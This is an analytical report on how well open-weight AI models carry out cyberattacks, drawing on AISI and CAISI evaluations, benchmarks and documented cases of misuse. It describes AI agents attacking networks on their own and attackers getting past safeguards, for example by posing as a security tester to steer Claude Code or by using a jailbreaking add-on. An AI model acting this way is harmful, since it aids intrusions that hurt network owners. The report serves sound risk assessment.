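
In Tenable's test of DeepSeek-R1, people ran the code, worked out why it failed and fixed it. An AI agent does this work itself and can keep going for hours, so by 2026 testers were asking whether an open model could break into a computer network without human help.

The strongest open model of July 2026 succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a small simulated network with weak defences. The best closed models succeeded in most of their attempts. No published test seems to show an open model breaking into a network that people were actively defending.

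### Why testers turned to agents

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models of 2023 completed cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Lyptus Research measured AI models' progress on cyberattack tasks by how long the tasks take human experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that two closed models from early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. The task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When Lyptus raised the limit on how much text GPT-5.3 Codex could process from two million tokens (short pieces of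 text) to ten million, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

AI has also carried out real attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) dates the shift from AI that assists hackers to AI that does the hacking to late 2025, when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both cases involved closed models. Booz Allen sells cyber services, but the evidence for both incidents doesn't depend on its report.

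### How testers measure attacks

The simplest tests consist of questions. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites a score of over 90% for DeepSeek-R1 on a difficult test of offensive cyber knowledge from MITRE, an American research organisation, but R1 did far worse when it had to act rather than answer questions.

Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag problems, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weakened program or system and retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench asks the model to exploit known flaws in web applications. CAISI published scores on both tests when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025.

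| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| **Closed** | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.5% | 65.6% |

The original R1 had extensive knowledge of hacking but was poor at doing it. Open models improved quickly during 2025, and gpt-oss scored slightly higher on Cybench than Claude Opus 4, a closed model released a few months earlier.

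Exploit-development tests are harder. CAISI took its agentic tasks for GLM-5.2 from ExploitBench, a Chrome test that gives a model both the flawed software and the patch that fixes it. CAISI awards credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The score is the share of milestones reached across 41 flaws, so a model can score 30% without completing an exploit.

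A cyber range is a simulated network of machines and services in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the final goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the most capable open model in cyber tests when AISI and CAISI assessed it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either of the two main tests.

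| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench: score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: full code execution, of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

UK AISI and CAISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the two best succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts.

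A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The gap between one success and seven is still probably real, because two equally capable models would differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, about half the total, but those steps are less than half the work of the attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

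The gap between Kimi K3 and the US models is largest in the exploit results. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. With a score of 0 out of 41, its true rate could still be as high as about 7%, far below the US models' average of nearly half. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

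*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, suggests that this gap may come from the model's training data. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of one of Anthropic's models. That output would contain little about exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is speculative and depends on an unproven accusation. A simpler possibility is that Moonshot put less effort into training for exploit work.

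### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4

CAISI tested the two other leading open models of mid-2026 separately. CTF-Archive is its own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21% |
| **Closed** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48% | 38% |
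| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 66% | 57% |

DeepSeek V4's score of 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI (2026) ran only some of the problems and inferred the results for the rest statistically. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, also scored 32%.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and well below that of the strongest closed models. (Its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 21% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, so a difference of a few points means little.)

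Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a more favorable result from two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, which found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. These results don't necessarily conflict with CAISI's. Finding a flaw, the skill defenders need most, is a different task from building an attack that uses it, and an attacker has to do both.

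### How many months behind

To estimate how far an open model lags behind closed ones, testers find the closed model with a similar score and count the months between the two releases. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate, of four to seven months, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

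AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which had four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier. The gap was larger on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even at its release.

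| Estimate | Open model | Lag on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering that the testers used different tasks. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

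A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't show that open models would reach the April level by August, and AISI says its result does not predict whether they will.

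### What switching off the safeguards does

AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards off, so that filters would not lower their scores. The 28.5 steps and 20 full exploits therefore came from versions the public can't ordinarily use.

This comparison is useful for judging how far open developers are behind, but not for judging what a stranger with bad intentions can obtain. That person could get roughly the tested performance from Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't interfere. To use a leading US model for the same attack, they would have to get past its filters without the provider closing their account. AISI and CAISI did not report how far the public versions would get on the simulated network, so for an ordinary attacker the gap could be much smaller than four to seven months, or an open model could already be the better tool.

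The tests may also underestimate the open models' abilities. AISI did not try to tune the models for hacking and thinks its set-up slightly underestimates them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again. An attacker with the weights could also train the model on hacking tasks. Booz Allen argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because the software and tools around it also affect how well it attacks.

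The open models are also cheaper. At list prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck in the same place.

Running the strongest open models privately is much harder than downloading them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts Kimi K3's weights at about 1.56 terabytes, and a configuration from Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised processors. Open models small enough to fit on a single server score noticeably lower on general tests, so an attacker who insists on complete privacy may be further behind than the published lags suggest.

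### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones network has no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no consequences for setting off an alarm. Its designers also deliberately included an attack route, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it and gives it initial access.

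The simulation's lack of defenders matters most for an unreliable model. A model that succeeds 10% of the time there has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team, who could then shut the attacker out. Even a small risk of detection at each step also adds up over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of drawing attention (a figure invented for illustration), the attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), which would cut a 10% success rate to about 2%.

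AISI has since built harder networks. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about a simulated network with stronger security and no planted attack route. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI has not published results for an open model on Zero Energy.

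Zero Energy is still easier than a well-run company's network. Its machines had automated protection, but it had no security staff to respond to incidents. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

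OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models continue to lag closed models by four to seven months, one would match it between January and April 2027. The lag is an average over past releases and could easily lengthen when a new closed model is much more capable than earlier ones.

### Open models released since August 2026

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best-documented of the newer open models. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested. These are Z.ai's own figures, and if it tested the public versions of its rivals' models, the filters on those versions may have lowered their scores.

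Independent results are less favourable but still show progress. Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model on this index, about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Which closed models those are depends on the date Epoch AI counts from. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August falls before Claude Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the gap back from late October, which would place GLM-5.3 at about the level of April's closed models.

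*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), another Epoch AI experiment, provides the strongest evidence on real software. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive them in an update. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. ExploitBench has a similar set-up, in which the model also sees the fix, but GLM-5.2 failed to achieve full code execution there. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one of the Firefox attacks made it possible to steal files from a user's computer, which can be easier than taking over the computer.

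Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has argued that fears about open models are exaggerated, points out that the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert treats GLM-5.3 as having reached the level of ability that Anthropic considered, in April, too dangerous for general release. He thinks an open release of Mythos Preview would have sped up attacks without causing a disaster, though he says he is nervous about that judgement after disclosures of serious software flaws surged in October. Such disclosures can come from defenders as well as attackers, so they are weak evidence either way.

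The evaluation company Vals also compared a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that DeepSeek's model met 73% of objectives on two simulated company networks and OpenAI's met 81%. On the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. If the overall figures are simple averages of the two tests, as the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* suggests, DeepSeek's model did slightly better on the easier network, meeting about 78% of objectives compared with 75% for OpenAI's. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

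This gap is much smaller than the one AISI and CAISI found between Kimi K3 and its rivals. DeepSeek may have improved, or the Vals networks may have been easier. The summaries don't identify the DeepSeek model or explain how Vals counted objectives, so this result is weaker evidence than the government tests.

Newer open models include Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier at the start of December. These figures are for general ability, not hacking.

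### Is uplift easier to show than in biology?

A hacking agent carries out the attack itself, whereas in the biology trials the model could only advise and the person had to do the laboratory work. Testing the model alone, one of the three comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, is therefore much more informative for hacking. If Kimi K3 completes the simulated attack in about one attempt in ten, a person who can do nothing except start the agent should succeed about that often. Without a model, the same person would have almost no chance at a task that takes an expert some 20 hours. Within the simulation, that difference is uplift for a novice, and the novice's lack of skill can't cancel it out as it could in the laboratory.

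Real attackers are rarely that helpless, though, because they can use automated scanners, published attack tools and stolen passwords bought from other criminals. These should work well on a weakly defended network with a planted route, such as The Last Ones, but nobody seems to have published how far a moderately skilled person gets on it with them. Kimi K3's 17 steps would be a large gain if that person usually reached step 5, and very little if they usually reached step 20. For a skilled attacker, the gain may be mostly in speed and in the number of targets they can attack at once, which a success rate on one network doesn't measure.

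Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, where a person steering the agent might have improved the results. Researchers could measure this on the same networks by giving some testers their usual tools and others those tools plus an open model, while a security team tries to catch them. Companies already pay professionals to try to break into their networks, so researchers could run the same comparison on real systems with the owners' permission. It would show how often an open model gets past people who are trying to stop it, which no published test of open models has measured.

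## Whether criminals and state hackers use open reasoning models

Criminals and state hackers use open-weight models, and DeepSeek's appear in most of the better-documented cases. The same people often also use closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Investigators seldom say which version of an open model an attacker used, so it is often unclear whether it was a reasoning model. There seems to be no well-documented case of a successful attack using a downloaded model that someone had modified so that it no longer refused requests.

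A claim that attackers use a model may be based only on talk on a criminal forum. Other claims are based on published hacking tools, or on malware that contacts a model while it runs. The best evidence comes from break-ins where investigators recovered the attacker's files and could see what the model did.

### Talk on criminal forums

Soon after R1's release, Check Point reported that criminals were "quickly shifting from ChatGPT" to DeepSeek and Qwen. Its examples included people sharing jailbreaks for DeepSeek, discussing how to use it to get past banks' fraud checks, and writing password-stealing programs with Qwen. Check Point gave no counts and did not name the model versions. In one example, spammers used ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek together to improve their scripts, which does not show a shift away from ChatGPT. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) also lists ChatGPT and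 OpenAI's service for programmers as the most popular with criminals. At first, criminals probably added the Chinese models to the tools they already used.

Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine that criminals seemed to be experimenting with Qwen more than with any other model. Check Point attributed this to the Chinese models having free versions and few restrictions. The early interest was probably not about reasoning, because Alibaba's main Qwen models were ordinary chat models at that time. The Qwen3 series, which can reason, came out a few months later.

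Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that, a year later, forum users were keen to run their own models to avoid moderation, account bans and a record of their requests, but were getting poor results. They estimated that a good private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train, and said that without such investment the models "hallucinate a lot". A seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". The two uncensored models that Check Point Research names are from 2023, and neither is a reasoning model.

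The digest also cites a comparison by the makers of RAPTOR, an open-source tool that lets security researchers use models to write exploits. Closed models consistently produced code that compiled, at about three cents per flaw, while the makers marked locally run models as "often broken". The closed models included GPT-4, so the comparison was already dated and is weak evidence about GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Those open models are stronger but also much larger, so they don't solve the forum users' hardware problem.

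### Tools that anyone can download

In July 2025, a Chinese group called Cyberspike published Villager, a tool that automates attacks on computer systems. The user types an objective in plain language, and an AI model breaks it into smaller tasks, chooses from a collection of standard hacking programs and makes a new plan when a step fails (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025, *Cyberspike Villager*). Cyberspike presents Villager as a product for people who test security with permission.

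Villager used DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model, so it is not an example of someone using an open reasoning model. It does show how a model that can plan might help a less skilled attacker. An expert could run the same programs without Villager, but a beginner might not know which one to try next.

Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, and they name no victims. They counted 10,030 downloads in two months, but researchers and automated copying services also download packages, so the count doesn't show how many people used the tool. They also treat the presence of Cyberspike's software on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, as confirmation that attackers already use such tools, but an upload shows only that somebody had a copy. Their worry about future misuse is more reasonable, since criminals have adopted legitimate testing tools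 before, and Cyberspike's earlier product was largely a repackaged version of well-known malware.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek accidentally built a working ransomware strain* reports that Check Point classified 1,383 files linked to DeepSeek as malicious or dangerous. One contained a working method of attacking Android phones, which DeepSeek had produced in response to a broad and unrealistic request. The files are evidence that people get malicious code from DeepSeek's models, as the security companies' tests had already found, but not that anyone used it in an attack. Some may come from researchers or curious amateurs.

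### Malware that contacts a model

In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET reported finding the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. According to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*, the malware used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models, to write malicious scripts on the infected machine. ESET said at the time that PromptLock looked like a prototype or unfinished work.

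The ransomware was a prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, built it with colleagues to show that language models could carry out a complete attack without the user writing code, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET learned this two days after its announcement and published a correction, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

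PromptLock is the clearest example of an open reasoning model inside malware, but nobody used it in an attack. Its creators were security researchers who knew what ransomware has to do and designed the software around the model with that knowledge, so the prototype doesn't show that someone without it could have done the same. The episode is also a reason for caution about Villager, because PromptLock's samples were on VirusTotal too, and an experienced security company mistook them for the work of criminals.

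In June 2025, Google saw APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware it calls PROMPTSTEAL. Ukrainian investigators also reported the malware, which posed as an image generator while secretly sending requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service. The model returned short Windows commands for collecting information and documents. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes Google as saying that the hackers used the malware against Ukraine, and that this was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

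This is strong evidence that hackers use open models, but weak evidence that the models let them do things they otherwise couldn't. Qwen2.5-Coder is not a reasoning model, and anyone who could build the rest of the program could have written the simple commands it produced. The hackers may have left the commands out of the program so that security software would be less likely to recognise it. The drawback for them was that the program depended on a company that could see the requests and cut off access.

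### Break-ins where investigators found the attacker's files

#### The firewall campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan each stage, based on what Amazon's investigators found on the attacker's poorly protected server. In several organisations, the attacker then obtained complete databases of login credentials.

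The attacker didn't need an unknown software flaw because the firewalls had login pages open to the internet and weak passwords, with no second authentication step. The attacker mostly failed against better-protected targets, and their own notes list patched systems and closed connections. AWS judges that the attacker had low to medium skill and could not debug failed exploits.

AWS did not name the AI services. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reports that researchers from Cyber and Ramen and Ctrl-Alt-Int3l traced them to Claude and DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek wrote scripts to scout networks and extract settings from hacked firewalls. Cybersecurity News gives a different division of labour, in which DeepSeek produced attack plans and Claude assessed vulnerabilities. Both could be true of a campaign that lasted more than a month. Neither account gives DeepSeek's version, so it is unclear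 whether it was a reasoning model. (Cybersecurity News also mentions over 2,500 devices in 106 countries. These are devices that the attacker's software processed, which need not mean that the attacker got into them all.)

Without AI, the attacker could probably still have broken into some of these firewalls, because criminals have long used automated tools to guess passwords. But AWS says the number and variety of custom tools would normally point to a well-resourced team, so the models seem to have greatly increased the scale of the attack. DeepSeek's contribution is much harder to judge because the attacker also had access to Claude.

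#### The hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42 has published the most detailed account of an attacker using DeepSeek. A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai sent orders to an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent used DeepSeek to choose its actions. Unit 42 recovered the agent's log from 7 May 2026.

The agent began with a known flaw in one product. It downloaded published attack code, searched 84 installations and found one with a vulnerable version, but that installation's settings made the attack impossible. The agent gave up on that product, compared ten product families and chose another with about 647,000 installations worldwide. It checked roughly 40 of the 25,209 in China and found three with vulnerable versions, but failed to break into any of them. It also scanned more than 50 others and found nothing it could use.

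The same hacker also attacked by hand, using conventional scripts. Unit 42 confirmed that these attacks stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. These 14 were the only confirmed successes among more than 460 targets. This is not a fair comparison with DeepSeek, because the manual attacks used different flaws against different targets.

The hacker may also have used AI for the manual work. He or she had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, full access to the folders used to develop attacks, and had turned off storage of its responses. Unit 42 finds the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks notable but cannot confirm that Codex did any of the work. If it did, a closed model may have contributed more than DeepSeek.

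Unit 42 does not say which DeepSeek model the agent used. It calls DeepSeek the agent's "reasoning engine", but this describes DeepSeek's role in the agent and doesn't show whether the model was trained to reason. DeepSeek was probably offering V4 on its own service by then, so the agent's model was probably a reasoning model.

According to Unit 42, the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting analysis in minutes. That is hard to believe, because the search checked about 40 machines, which an ordinary script could do quickly. Unit 42's other conclusion is better supported. When the agent failed, it chose a new target without help. It failed because of how the targets were set up, and might have succeeded against less carefully configured ones.

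When asked to share files, the agent also exposed the hacker by making the hacker's whole working folder public, including passwords for AI services, lists of targets and the agent's own logs.

#### Chinese state-linked groups

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, says it has obtained scripts and logs that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports three examples. The group Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

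The third task doesn't require a language model, because standard tools have done it for years. A model helps more by writing exploit code, but experienced state hackers often have people who can do that, so they are likely to gain speed more than new abilities. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, but it gives no starting figure or period. The groups may also have hired more people, or TeamT5 may have become better at detecting their attacks.

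NDTV also reports that, according to TeamT5, hackers choose DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and easy to customise, and has weaker safeguards against hacking than Western models. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

Attackers also used closed models. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Another security firm, CyCraft, found that a start-up selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The attackers behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which targeted 30 organisations, also used Claude. Regalado and Rousseau's company has since announced a case in which one group used Grok, Kimi and Claude against Latin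 American banks, so a single attacker may combine open and closed models.

### Hosted services and downloaded copies

The cases differ in where the open model ran, which determines who could have stopped the attacker.

| Case | Open model | Reasoning model? | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | DeepSeek V3 | No | Not clear |
| PromptLock, a university prototype | gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Through Ollama, software for running downloaded models |
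| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | Hugging Face's online service |
| Firewall campaign | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown | A commercial service |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, version unknown | Probably | DeepSeek's own service |
| Chinese state-linked groups | DeepSeek, version unknown | Unknown | Not stated |

The university prototype is the only case that certainly involved a privately run reasoning model. In at least three of the others, the attacker sent requests to a company's servers, so the company could have applied filters, kept records or closed the account. In the case of the hacker in Zhuhai, OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 reports no similar response from DeepSeek.

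These attackers seem to have cared less about being able to download the model than about its price and lax safeguards. Unit 42 thinks the hacker in Zhuhai chose the most permissive model available. This gives some support to the failure view, because better refusals on DeepSeek's service might have made the hacker's work harder. However, the agent software came with a jailbreaking add-on, so the hacker might have got around them.

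Stricter controls on DeepSeek's service might also push attackers towards other companies that host the same open model, or towards running their own copies. Skilled groups with money could run a private copy, but complaints on criminal forums suggest that less skilled criminals would find this difficult, at least for now. One person could instead run an unrestricted model and sell access to others. Check Point Research saw early signs of this in operators who offered to generate forbidden material for others, but notes that earlier "dark LLM" services largely failed to deliver what they promised.

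### Plots and attacks by terrorists

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real terrorist plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organization links them to more than 70 deaths.

The totals do not separate open models from closed ones, or reasoning models from ordinary ones, so they don't show that any of these plotters used an open reasoning model. Because many cases become public only after an arrest or trial, the count mostly reflects what people were doing months or years earlier. Some of the plots may have begun before R1 existed, when a plotter who wanted AI help would most likely have used a popular chat app.

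The link to 70 deaths also doesn't mean that AI caused them. One attack with many victims could account for much of the total, and the attacker might have gone ahead using a search engine instead. To estimate how much AI mattered, researchers would need to read the conversations in each case and determine what the plotter learned and whether they acted on it. Court records sometimes make this possible. The number of cases is evidence that terrorists have used AI, but it isn't enough to estimate how much AI helped them.

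### Why downloaded models are hard to see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read users' requests and look for patterns, which is one reason so many reports of misuse concern closed models. Google's threat reports, for example, draw on its investigations of break-ins, its own research and its Gemini models. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to work faster on scouting, deception and malware, and by May the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have come to rely on language models as "essential tools". These reports can show that attackers are using AI more, but Google cannot tell from Gemini's records how many of them also use DeepSeek.

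Nobody has records of use for a downloaded model, because the user needs no account and the developer doesn't know that the user exists. Any evidence is on the attacker's own computer or in what the attacker leaves behind, and finished software rarely shows which model helped to write it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with what it believes is an AI-assisted exploit for a previously unknown flaw, though it isn't certain that AI was involved.

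Investigators can easily miss that hackers used AI. VoidLink is a sophisticated set of hacking tools for Linux systems. One developer produced its more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week with a paid AI programming tool from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Check Point Research at first thought a team had spent months on it, and learned the truth only because the developer left planning documents exposed.

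Carelessness also exposed the firewall attacker, the hacker in Zhuhai and the start-up that used ChatGPT, whose screenshots were on a public shared drive. The best-documented cases therefore come disproportionately from people who made mistakes. Investigators are least likely to catch careful attackers, who are probably more skilled and better able to run a private model. Check Point Research similarly reports that more capable criminals leave far fewer traces on forums.

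#### How much the missing cases prove

Missing evidence counts for something only if investigators would probably have seen the evidence had it existed. Suppose that N attackers use private copies of open reasoning models, and that investigators have a chance d of discovering this about each of them. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that investigators find no cases at all is

(1 − d)ᴺ.

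If d is 1%, the chance of finding none is about 37% with 100 such attackers and about 5% with 300. An empty record would be compatible with 100 attackers but would make 300 or more unlikely. If d were 10%, as it might be for people who use a hosted service, an empty record would make even 30 unlikely (0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%). Both values of d are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, so we can't infer how common private use is from the lack of cases.

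Criminals' forum posts help a little. They describe what the criminals have tried, and the complaints about cost and quality are direct evidence that few of them were getting good results from private models in early 2026. For less skilled criminals, the missing cases therefore probably reflect limited use. This inference is much weaker for state hackers, who don't ask for advice on public forums and can afford the hardware.

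Sceptics can also point to the results of attacks instead of the tools used. Victims would notice a large rise in successful attacks by unskilled people even if no one could identify the model involved. This argument works for ransomware, where the damage is obvious, but less well for espionage, which victims may not notice for years. It works poorly for biological weapons, because a long period without an attack is weak evidence that no one is preparing one.

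Police could get a first estimate of how often offenders run their own language models by recording whether each computer they seize contains one, and which model it is. Hosted services leave few files behind, but a downloaded model is hard to overlook because even a small one usually takes up several gigabytes. The estimate would still miss offenders who are never arrested.
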